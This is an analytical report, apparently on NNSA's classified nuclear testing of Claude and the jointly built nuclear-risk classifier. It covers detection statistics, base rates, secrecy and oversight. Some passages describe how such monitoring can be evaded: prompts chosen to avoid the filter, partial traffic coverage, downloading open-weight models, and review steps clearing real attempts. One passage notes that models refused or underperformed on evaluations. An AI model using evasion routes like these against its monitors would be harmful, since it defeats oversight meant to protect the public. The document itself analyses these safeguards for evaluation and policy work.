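The rule follows from the chance that a test reveals no secrets. If the model reveals a secret with probability *p* on each prompt, the chance that it reveals none in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 prompts, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a model with a rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the limit for any number of prompts. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

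The prompts have to be independent. If testers write 30 questions and word each one ten ways, they have 300 prompts, but the model may treat all ten versions of a question the same way. In the worst case, the test gives no more information than 30 prompts would, and the limit rises to about 10%.

The limit also applies only to prompts of the kind that the testers used. A clean result from 300 single questions in English sets no limit on the rate for long conversations, other languages or a model connected to a search engine. If 250 of the 300 prompts concern one subject and 50 another, the limit for the second subject alone is about 6%. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and will keep using any approach that seems to work.

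The rule holds only if the graders recognise every revealing answer. If they notice only half of them, a clean result from 300 prompts limits the true rate to about 2% instead of 1%. If they can't recognise any, they will get a clean result however many secrets the model reveals. Uncleared graders may recognise almost none of the answers that match secret facts, so asking more questions can't make up for their lack of access.

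A rate just under 1% might still be too high for a model with many users. At that rate, someone who asked 100 such questions would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent prompts with no revealing answers. At five minutes per answer, a cleared expert would need 2,500 hours to grade them, more than a year of full-time work.

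## How secret findings became a filter for public use

Cleared experts can grade a few hundred answers from a model, but the public has too many conversations with Claude every day for them to read. To apply NNSA's findings to those conversations, Anthropic needed a program that could run on its own computers and apply some of the experts' judgement without containing any secrets. In 2025, it worked with NNSA and the national laboratories to build a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and benign ones. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

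### A list of warning signs

The filter is based on a year of red-teaming by NNSA staff in a secure environment. They probably learned how attempts to get weapons help from a model differ from the questions of an engineering student or a hospital physicist. NNSA drew on this work to write its nuclear risk indicators, a list of signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. The list is not classified, so Anthropic's staff could receive it, but NNSA controls who else does. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published any of the signs.

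NNSA could share this list of warning signs even though it can't share its detailed test results. The results would show which of a model's claims about weapons are true, while the list only describes what worrying requests look like. Similarly, a central bank could ask print shops to watch for customers who want a certain kind of paper and ask about colour-changing ink, without telling the shops how it makes its notes.

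The bank would still have revealed that the paper matters. NNSA had a similar problem, since a very specific list would show which steps its experts consider critical, while a vague one would flag ordinary physics students. If the best sign of a serious weapons programme is secret, it can't be on the list, and the filter can't use it. Outsiders can't tell how much NNSA left out for this reason.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built and checked the filter

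Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, but the company hasn't explained how. Developers often train a classifier on labelled examples, but they can also give a language model a list of criteria and ask it to judge each conversation. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier, which suggests that the classifier learned at least partly from examples.

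Anthropic's own account describes a cycle of testing and revision:

1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier based on NNSA's feedback, and the two repeated the process.

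"Synthetic" here means that Anthropic made up the prompts instead of taking them from users. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300, and a company spokesperson said Anthropic used them to protect users' privacy.

Synthetic prompts also solved NNSA's problem. The agency couldn't hand over questions from its classified tests, and Anthropic didn't want to give a national security agency its customers' conversations. Because the synthetic prompts contained neither secret information nor customer conversations, staff on both sides could read them and discuss whether the filter had judged them correctly. Anthropic said bridging the gap between the agency and the company was harder than the technical work.

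NNSA's feedback on these prompts also reveals less than grades on answers to weapons questions would. If the agency agrees that a request is concerning, Anthropic learns that the request would worry an expert, but not how to answer it. However, Anthropic calls the test items both "prompts" and "exchanges", so some may have included a reply from the model. NNSA would have needed to be more careful with those, because calling a reply concerning could hint that it was correct.

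Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list, and NNSA's examples shaped the test prompts and probably reflect the same ideas about what is dangerous. The test therefore mostly measures whether the classifier recognises the dangers NNSA had in mind. If someone in a real weapons programme asked questions that nobody at NNSA had thought of, the classifier might miss them, and the test would not reveal the gap, even with more prompts.

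The score would also overstate how well the filter handles new prompts if Anthropic tested the final version on prompts it had already used to improve the filter. The company could have avoided this by setting some prompts aside for a final test, but it hasn't said whether it did.

### The August 2025 results

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that in preliminary testing the filter had detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged no benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly.

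The filter missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts but did not flag any benign conversations as harmful. Axios first reported that it had mislabelled benign conversations, then corrected its story.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were concerning, but the share can be calculated from its percentages. The filter missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no other errors, and these misses made up 3.8% of all labels. So about 73% of the prompts were concerning (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73) and about 27% were benign.

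If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 benign. The actual total was probably slightly higher, because exactly 300 prompts cannot produce both percentages. The smallest total above 300 that fits is 312, with 12 missed prompts and roughly 80 benign ones.

The filter produced zero false positives on 81 benign prompts, but by the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3/81, or about 3.7%. If it missed 12 of about 230 concerning prompts, its true miss rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%.

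Both ranges assume that the prompts were independent and resembled real conversations. The true uncertainty may be larger, because Anthropic generated the prompts from a set of examples whose size it hasn't published.

Anthropic wrote that the results suggested the filter "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". The test used only about 80 benign prompts, too few to support this claim for a public service. A test of that size can rule out frequent false alarms, but not a rate of one in every hundred benign conversations.

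### Why most flags could be wrong

Concerning prompts also made up a far larger share of the test than they do of real traffic. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, and presumably only a small fraction of those concern weapons development. Nobody has published the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that concern weapons development, so the calculations below use assumed figures.

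Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The filter correctly flags a share *d* × *b* of all nuclear conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* × (1 − *b*). The share of flags that are right is therefore:

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning, a million conversations include 100 concerning ones, and the filter catches about 95 of them. If it also flags 3.7% of the 999,900 benign conversations, it produces about 37,000 false alarms, and only about 0.26% of its flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and 8.7% of its flags would be correct.

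The table shows how much the answer depends on these two unknown numbers. It uses the published detection rate of 94.8% throughout.

| Assumed share of nuclear conversations that are concerning | Flags that are right if the false-positive rate is 3.7% | Flags that are right if the false-positive rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.26% | 8.7% |

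In Anthropic's test, 73% of the prompts were concerning, so nearly 99% of the filter's flags would have been correct even with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. In public use, most of the same filter's flags could be false alarms if concerning prompts are much rarer.

The overall accuracy of 96.2% is even less informative about performance on real traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, a program that labels every conversation benign is 99.99% accurate but detects none of the concerning ones.

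For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, the filter could wrongly flag only about one benign conversation in 10,500. To show that its error rate was that low, testers would need to run about 32,000 independent benign prompts without a false flag. Anthropic could generate that many, but NNSA's experts would struggle to check all the labels.

A filter whose flags are mostly wrong can still be useful if someone reviews them. In the worst case calculated here, the filter flags about 37,000 of a million conversations, including 95 of the 100 concerning ones. A flagged conversation is about 26 times as likely to be concerning as an average one. It would be hard to defend punishing users automatically or reporting them to the authorities because of a single flag.

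### What happened in real use

Anthropic was already running the filter on real conversations by the time of the announcement. It called the filter an "experimental addition" to its safeguards and said it was monitoring "a percentage" of Claude traffic, but did not give the number.

Reports differ on whether the filter blocks conversations or only flags them. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations, including any that could help someone build a dirty bomb. Anthropic's announcement describes monitoring and flagging, and mentions weapons development but not dirty bombs. Its account of wrong flags also fits monitoring better, because a later step reviewed several flagged conversations together. If the filter only monitors, a wrong flag need not interrupt a student's homework, but a user with bad intentions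 may get an answer before anyone reviews the flag.

Monitoring only part of the traffic lowers the detection rate, though persistent users are easier to catch. If the filter checked a random 10% of conversations, it would catch about 9.5% of the concerning ones. Someone who held 20 concerning conversations would have about an 86% chance of triggering a flag, assuming each conversation's chance of being checked and detected was independent of the others.

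The filter had produced no false positives in the test, but it soon did in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used a second step, which it calls hierarchical summarization, to analyze multiple flagged conversations together. With the added context, this step correctly identified the conversations as harmless discussions of current events.

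Context should help, because one question about a country's uranium stockpile may look suspicious by itself, but hundreds of people asking similar questions on the day of a big news story are probably reading the news. Anthropic hasn't published error rates for the second step, so the rates here are invented to show how much it could help. If it kept 95% of the right flags and cleared 99% of the wrong ones, the share of right flags in the worst case above would rise from 0.26% to about 20%. The two steps together would catch about 90% of the concerning conversations, compared with 94.8% for the first step alone.

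The extra context could also mislead the second step. During a nuclear crisis, a person seeking weapons help might ask questions that resemble everyone else's, and a program that had learned to treat such questions as interest in the news could clear a real attempt. Anthropic described mistaken flags that the second step corrected, but did not say whether that step ever cleared a correct one.

Anthropic also decided which of these conversations were benign. NNSA had checked the labels in the synthetic test, but it could not check those for real conversations unless Anthropic shared the conversations, which the company had used synthetic data to avoid. This hardly matters for conversations about the news, which anyone can recognise. A technical conversation that looks like ordinary engineering is harder to judge, and a reviewer without a clearance may wrongly dismiss the flag.

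Finding the conversations that the filter missed is harder still, because they aren't flagged for review. If one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, and the filter has a false-positive rate of 3.7% and the published detection rate, reviewers would have to read about 185,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one miss. Customers would reasonably object to having that many private conversations read.

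An easier way to find misses is to send the filter conversations known to be concerning. Anthropic did this by accident when some of its red-teamers, unaware that the filter was running, entered deliberately concerning prompts during routine tests. The filter flagged the prompts as potentially harmful. This was a fairer check than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers didn't write their prompts with this filter in mind.

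Anthropic hasn't said how many prompts the red-teamers entered, or whether the filter missed any. Even if it had caught ten out of ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such prompts. The red-teamers' prompts may also have been more obvious than those of someone who wanted to avoid attention. The announcement gives no example of the filter catching an outsider who was trying to build a weapon, though such people may be so rare that there were none to catch.

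According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf considers the classifier "moot" if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Even then, the filter could do more than stop Claude from revealing secrets, because it looks for people who seem to want a weapon. Anthropic could investigate them or close their accounts even if Claude's answers were useless. Her objection does mean that a count of correct flags can't measure how much danger the filter prevented, because that depends on what Claude would have told the flagged users.

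### Whether the filter still runs

The Department of Energy's review of its dealings with Anthropic, which Salem reported in March 2026, could have ended updates to the filter. If newer models made new kinds of misuse possible, Anthropic would need NNSA to revise the list of indicators and check the filter again. The review didn't directly threaten the existing filter, because Anthropic already has the list and runs the filter on its own traffic.

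No public statement confirms that the filter is still running in late 2026. When Anthropic described its part in the government's Genesis Mission, it listed "co-development of a nuclear risk classifier" among its past projects with the Department. That suggests the joint work was finished, but Anthropic could still be using the classifier.

The best sign that nuclear monitoring continues is a job advertisement from July 2026, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026). The analyst would take over the existing monitoring work in this area, reading real conversations and deciding quickly whether each was benign research or "a credible attempt at harm". They would also investigate possible violations and help engineers improve the detection models. Anthropic required a degree in a field related to physics or nuclear science, or relevant experience, and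 preferred familiarity with NNSA guidelines.

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that this was one of 32 openings at Anthropic for people who would prevent dangerous uses of AI. The advertisement doesn't name the 2025 classifier, so Anthropic may have replaced it or merged it into a broader system. It does show that the company wanted a human specialist to review flagged conversations, a step that the base-rate calculation supports. The specialist would use knowledge of physics to assess the conversations that are hardest to judge. The listed requirements don't include a security clearance.

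Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, says much less about nuclear risk than about biology. Its contents list has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, although the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had a paragraph on them. Its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. For these, the company lists real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, a reward programme for people who report weaknesses, and plans to respond quickly when someone gets around the safeguards. The card also mentions real-time probes and later monitoring in general, but doesn't link them to nuclear conversations.

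The missing section doesn't show that Anthropic switched the filter off. A system card mainly reports on a new model, while the filter scans conversations and could work with many models. But since the card doesn't mention the filter, readers can't learn from it what share of traffic the filter covers or how often it is wrong. The only published figures are still those from August 2025, which describe an early version.

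### Whether other developers adopted it

When Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers, a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily adopt the filter.

Another developer could probably copy the method easily by generating synthetic prompts and running a similar cycle of revision, but it would need NNSA to provide the indicators and check the labels. It would also have to test the filter on its own traffic, because its customers may ask different questions. A company that mostly serves engineers could see far more harmless technical conversations about reactors, and therefore more false alarms.

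No other developer has publicly said that it uses NNSA's indicators or a filter based on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published five months after Anthropic's announcement, mentions classifiers that flag keywords as a possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work. It does not say that any Forum member has adopted them. The Forum also suggests removing certain information from models or limiting what nuclear operators make public. The Forum found "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures are needed and which industry should take them.

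Some developers may have adopted the method quietly, since a company has little reason to advertise how it watches for weapons builders. Amazon strengthened its filters after its own study found that a model improved plans for a radiological attack, which shows that a developer can act without NNSA's list. Outsiders cannot compare how many dangerous conversations Amazon's and Anthropic's filters catch, because the two companies have not tested them on the same prompts.

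Developers of open-weight models could use such a filter only on services they run themselves, so a weapon builder could avoid the filter by downloading the model.

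## How secrecy slows the growth of knowledge

Outside researchers can do little with the August 2025 figures for Anthropic's filter, because they have neither the prompts nor the list of indicators behind them. They know even less about NNSA's classified tests. A test adds to general knowledge only if people who did not run it can build on it, and for that they need:

- shared tasks, so that two teams measure the same thing;
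- a stated way of scoring;
- results that another team can repeat;
- scores that stay comparable from one year to the next;
- published errors, so that other teams don't repeat them.

Claude is a good case for comparison because Anthropic reports at length on the model's biological and chemical risks, while NNSA tests the model's nuclear knowledge in secret.

### What Anthropic publishes about biology and chemistry

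In September 2026 Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. For the system card, Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate the results for uplift and feasibility. The uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Feasibility is rated from 0 to 3.

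Anthropic reported that the experts disagreed. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the uplift scale, while another gave it a 0. If Anthropic had published only the average of those three ratings, readers would have seen a 2, which none of the chemists gave, and would have had no reason to ask what the dissenting chemist had noticed.

The card also gives scores for automated tests. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

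Anthropic had recently updated the software for the image test, and it published scores from both versions. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and publishing both sets of scores lets readers see that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models may come from the software.

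Anthropic plans to drop a test that measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. The test's automatic grader may reject designs that could work and pass others that could not. This gives any other developer that uses the test a reason to reconsider it.

This reporting has gaps too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an entire appendix blacked out for public safety. But the company marked the gap and explained it, so readers at least know something is missing.

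Developers also publish little for reasons other than secrecy law. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a published trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial was about biological weapons, and no classification rules like those for nuclear weapons prevented the other six from publishing one too.

### How the nuclear tests compare

| Requirement | Anthropic's biological and chemical tests | NNSA's nuclear tests |
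|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | Outside organisations supplied several of the tests | NNSA keeps its questions secret, and developers write their own |
| Stated scoring | Rating scales and thresholds are public | Anthropic receives "high-level metrics" of an unknown kind |
| Repeatable results | Several experts rate the model, and their disagreements are public | It is not known whether a second team checks the marks |
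| Comparison over time | Successive models take the same tests, and Anthropic notes changes | NNSA may track this, but it publishes no figures |
| Published errors | Anthropic and outside reviewers have reported several | None from the classified side |

The lack of stated scoring matters because even a single company can use "uplift" for several measurements. In the September system card, an uplift rating is an expert's opinion of how much a model helps. In an uplift trial, uplift is the difference between two groups of people. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an attacker's work. If NNSA reported that a model's nuclear uplift was "low", the public could not tell which of these it meant.

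The Frontier Model Forum wants AI developers to reach a shared understanding of nuclear threats, evaluations and safeguards. That could give developers common test tasks, but not the ones NNSA uses.

The contrast is clearest with errors. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological filters had not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Discussing Model 2, an unreleased internal model, the company also admitted in the report that it was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements in its models (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

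METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, also found a mistake in the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". After seeing additional non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion.

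The only mistake made public in the nuclear work is that the filter wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news. This happened on the unclassified side, on Anthropic's own computers. NNSA's testers have presumably made mistakes too, since everyone who tests language models does, but other testers cannot learn from those mistakes.

Secrecy hurts NNSA less than it hurts outsiders, because NNSA staff can read everything that open researchers publish. For example, Anthropic found that refusals lowered its models' scores on several biological tests, so it took those scores from a version without safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. An NNSA tester can read this and check whether a low nuclear score has the same cause. If NNSA found a better way to tell whether a model refused or did not know the answer, Anthropic's biologists might never hear of it, even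 though the method would contain nothing about weapons.

### How nuclear risk left Anthropic's reports

The September 2026 system card leaves out nuclear risk, and the contents list of Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 has no nuclear evaluation either. The change seems to date from February 2026, when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks.

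Until its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, Anthropic treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category. It had extended that category in March 2025 by adding the higher threshold for help to state programmes. Two of the new policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns AI that automates research. None is specifically about nuclear weapons. The Opus 4.6 system card, from the same month, still had its paragraph on NNSA.

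The new policy lists weapons development among the fields in which automated research could be dangerous. But Anthropic wrote that for now it would test only whether models can automate AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

The February Risk Report uses the same four categories, and an appendix explains how Anthropic chooses its priorities. Anthropic looks for threats that are both highly damaging and highly likely, and where AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI is likely to change that. It also considers whether there would be early warning and whether work on one threat would help with others.

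The appendix doesn't mention nuclear weapons or explain why it leaves them out. One possible reason, based on the criteria, is that terrorists have never set off a nuclear device and the main obstacle is getting the material, which a model can't supply. This argument is much weaker for states, since several have built nuclear weapons, and the threshold Anthropic added in 2025 concerned state programmes. Anthropic may have had a different reason, such as having little to report because NNSA holds the results.

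The August 2026 Risk Report did not return to the subject. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the report covers misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. Weapons development was included in a check of whether AI was speeding up other technologies, and Mowshowitz summarises the result for most of these fields as too early to tell.

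None of this shows that the nuclear tests ended. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that it would handle legal requirements beyond the policy's scope in separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how the company assesses and reduces chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic published it to comply with a California law that took effect in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) also lists nuclear risks among those the framework covers.

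Anthropic has been inconsistent in what it asks of lawmakers. In 2025 it proposed a framework for federal legislation that would have required developers to address nuclear harms. Another proposal, from its policy staff, prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not nuclear weapons.

Readers of the system cards can no longer tell whether NNSA tested Fable 5.1 and found nothing worrying, found something worrying that Anthropic then fixed, or did not test the model at all. The nuclear paragraph in the earlier cards contained no results, but readers could at least tell from it that NNSA had tested those models.

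Since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has required the company to disclose in general terms when it removes something from the public version of a Risk Report. This rule doesn't solve the problem, because a subject that the report never covered does not count as a removal.

### How secret fields check their own work

A field can still learn in secret. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, yet its weapons laboratories have continued to improve their understanding of how weapons work and age, partly through peer review conducted only among people with security clearances.

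By law, the heads of the three weapons laboratories must assess the state of the country's nuclear weapons every year. Each must use a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the assessment. Livermore and Los Alamos also examine each other's weapons. The visiting team gets the design information and old test data, runs its own calculations and compares its conclusions with the home team's. This is a fairly strong check because the two laboratories have been rivals since the 1950s and developed their simulation programs separately, so the same error is unlikely to appear in both programs.

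JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the government since 1960, can study secret work from outside the laboratories. Many of its members have clearances but do not depend on a laboratory for their careers. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' research on how the plutonium cores of US weapons age and agreed that most types would last at least a century. The evidence stayed secret, but NNSA made the conclusion public, so members of Congress could use it when they debated whether the country needed a new plant to make cores.

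There is no public sign that model testing has a similar system. The 2024 national security memorandum required the Department of Energy to tell the president each year whether its test methods were adequate, which left the Department to judge its own tests. Under a check like the one for weapons, Livermore and Los Alamos could each write a set of questions without seeing the other's, then both test the same model. If they reached opposite conclusions, at least one set of questions would need revision.

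Such a review would probably be better at finding mistakes in physics than mistakes in testing. The people best qualified to judge an answer about weapons all work on the classified side, but many of those who know how to get the most out of a language model, or how a badly designed test can give misleading results, work at AI companies and universities. The laboratories have AI specialists, and Los Alamos has published its own nuclear question set, but these specialists are a small part of the field, and only those with a need to know can see any particular test.

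Livermore's Nth Country Experiment shows how long outsiders may have to wait for classified results. The physicists' design went through its hypothetical test in 1967, but the Department of Energy did not release even part of the report until 1995. Until then, outside researchers studying how much a small team could do with public sources lacked the best evidence on the question.

The report contained a weapon design, so officials had more reason to withhold it than they would for the number of questions in a model test. But delay does more damage in AI. The report was still useful when it appeared in 1995 because the laws of physics had not changed since 1967. With the same 28-year delay, an account of NNSA's first tests of Claude would reach the public in 2052, when the model would be only of historical interest.

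### What NNSA could publish

NNSA could publish some information about its tests without publishing the questions. The options below differ in how much they would help researchers and in what sensitive information they could reveal.

**Methods without questions.** NNSA could state how many questions it asks, how often it repeats each one, whether the safeguards are off, and which tools the model can use. It could also report how well its graders agree. Suppose two cleared experts each mark 10 of 100 answers as dangerous, but only 5 of these are the same answers. They also agree that 85 answers are harmless, so they agree on 90% overall, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each marked 10 answers at random would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

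κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement between graders, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. From a value of 0.44, readers would learn that the graders often differ about which answers are dangerous, but not what any of the answers said. The main risk of publishing methods is revealing gaps in the testing. If NNSA said that it tested only in English, for example, an attacker would try another language. NNSA could leave out such details and still publish the rest.

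NNSA could compare the scores of people who have a model with those of people who have only the internet, and publish the difference. Anthropic's biological trial, which the Future of Life Institute describes, worked this way. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

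If NNSA reported only that a model raised people's scores by 12 percentage points, readers would not know whether the scores rose from 5% to 17% or from 80% to 92%. A larger gain reveals more about the scores, because a gain of 70 points is possible only if the people with the model scored at least 70%. Weapon builders could also learn from a large gain which model to use. NNSA could publish results in broad bands, or delay reporting a large gain until the developer had strengthened its safeguards. It would have to delay some small gains too, or the public could take every delay as a sign of a large gain.

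NNSA could report trends without naming the models by setting the score of the first model it tested at 100 and reporting later scores relative to it, for example as 130 and 190. Researchers and legislators would learn whether the danger was growing and how fast, which is probably what they most need to know.

Keeping the models anonymous is difficult. If NNSA lists scores by date, anyone with a list of release dates can guess which model earned each score. Random order would make this harder, since four scores could be matched to four known models in 24 ways. Readers would also have a short list of developers to guess from, because few are publicly known to have supplied models to NNSA or its laboratories. Anthropic has done so for these tests, and OpenAI has put its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for the laboratories' own research. NNSA could make the guess harder by including open-weight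 models, which it can test without anyone's permission, and publishing one average for each year.

NNSA could look for a harmless public task on which models do well or badly in the same way as on its secret questions. Outsiders could then run the public task themselves. Anthropic has tried a harmless task of this sort in biology, asking five teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease with a model's help. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialists in plant disease from those of other biologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so that opinion is the only direct evidence of how much it helped.

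For a nuclear stand-in, NNSA would have to check the match on the classified side. Suppose it ranks five models on both tasks, and the rankings are identical except that the second and third models change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

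A match this close may mean very little, even though chance alone would produce one at least as good only about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orderings). Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a school history exam might put the five models in the same order. NNSA would need to show that the stand-in predicts the secret scores better than a general test does, and five models are too few to show that.

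By confirming a good match, NNSA would reveal that weapons work requires the same skills as the public task. That would reveal almost nothing if the skill were broad, such as finding the fault in an unfamiliar machine, but a narrow skill could point to a step that the experts consider critical. NNSA would also have to repeat the check regularly, because developers could train their models on the task once it was public, and a rising score might then reflect only that training.

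## Who can check the testers

If NNSA published trends in its results or how often its graders agreed, outsiders would know more about its tests but would still have to trust the figures. NNSA may have asked poor questions or reported the results wrongly, or the people who received a correct warning may have ignored it.

These failures would be visible to different people. Only someone who can read the questions and understands both weapons and language models could tell that the questions were poor. An auditor who knows no physics could find a reporting error by comparing the experts' marks with the report. Someone could find an ignored warning only by seeing both the classified warning and what the developer then did with its model.

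### Who is allowed to look

| Who | What they may see | What they have published |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and documents, if they ask for them | No review of the tests |
| The Department's inspector general | The Department's records, if the auditors have the right clearances | An audit of AI in intelligence work |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Records of most federal programmes, with the same condition | Its own test of four chatbots, on attacks that were not nuclear |
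| Cleared outside advisers | What the government asks them to study | No known review of the tests |
| Developers | Their own model, and whatever feedback NNSA gives them | Anthropic has described the partnership but not the results |
| Journalists | Interviews, public documents and records released on request | Reports that the tests exist and what they are for |
| Uncleared researchers | Public models and system cards | Tests of open nuclear science |

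Nobody in the table is known to have published a review of how NNSA tests models, though a secret review may exist. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) has a section for reviews that the office closed without disclosing them to the public.

Congress has the most power to check the testers. Its armed services committees oversee NNSA, and its appropriations committees fund it. Members can receive secret information because of their office, though their staff need clearances. But members have to know what to ask for, and the yearly assessment that the 2024 memorandum required was addressed to the president.

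Congress can also send auditors. An intelligence law for 2023 required inspectors general to examine how their agencies were adopting AI, which led to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024). A passage in a Senate report led GAO to review NNSA's science facilities. For the review, GAO staff visited Los Alamos and Sandia and interviewed contractors and officials, according to ExecutiveGov. A similar passage would probably be enough to start a review of model testing.

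The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General could start an audit without being asked. Its *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) lists AI among the Department's main challenges and recommends a comprehensive framework for governing it. The only AI audit it cites is about intelligence work.

However, the inspector general's office is shrinking. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* names the Department's growing AI programme as a focus for the inspector general, but requests 14% less money for the office than the year before. Its staff would fall from 355 in 2025 to 237. The office's regular cybersecurity audits cover only unclassified systems, so they would miss the computers on which NNSA tests models.

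A tester who thought managers had suppressed a result could go to the Department of Energy's inspector general, which is much safer than talking to a journalist about secrets. In the six months to March 2026, the inspector general's office received 4,465 hotline contacts, selected 387 for evaluation, and confirmed one case of retaliation against a whistleblower. This route may be the best chance of discovering an ignored warning, but it works only if a tester knows the warning was ignored.

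GAO can test a public chatbot without NNSA's cooperation. In spring 2026 it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO checked the answers partly by interviewing experts. If it ran a similar test on nuclear weapons, it would need cleared experts to grade the answers, and most of the people qualified to grade them are employed by NNSA or its laboratories.

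NNSA is supposed to supervise the contractors who run the laboratories. In October 2026 GAO reported that the agency had lost 236 of its 1,991 federal employees since early in the 2025 fiscal year. The remaining employees oversee about 70,000 contractor staff, or about 40 each, up from 35. GAO's figures cover the whole agency, and the number who work on model testing is not public.

Developers see the least of the test, but they know their model best. If Anthropic had made a model more capable and NNSA's metrics showed a large drop in danger, the company could ask whether the test had stopped working. But it would have little incentive to ask, because a low score is good news for a company that wants to release a model.

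Journalists can request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold classified information, but they might release a contract, a date or the number of models tested. So far, reporters have depended heavily on what the participants chose to tell them. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company*, for example, drew on Anthropic's announcement.

### When the tester is also a customer

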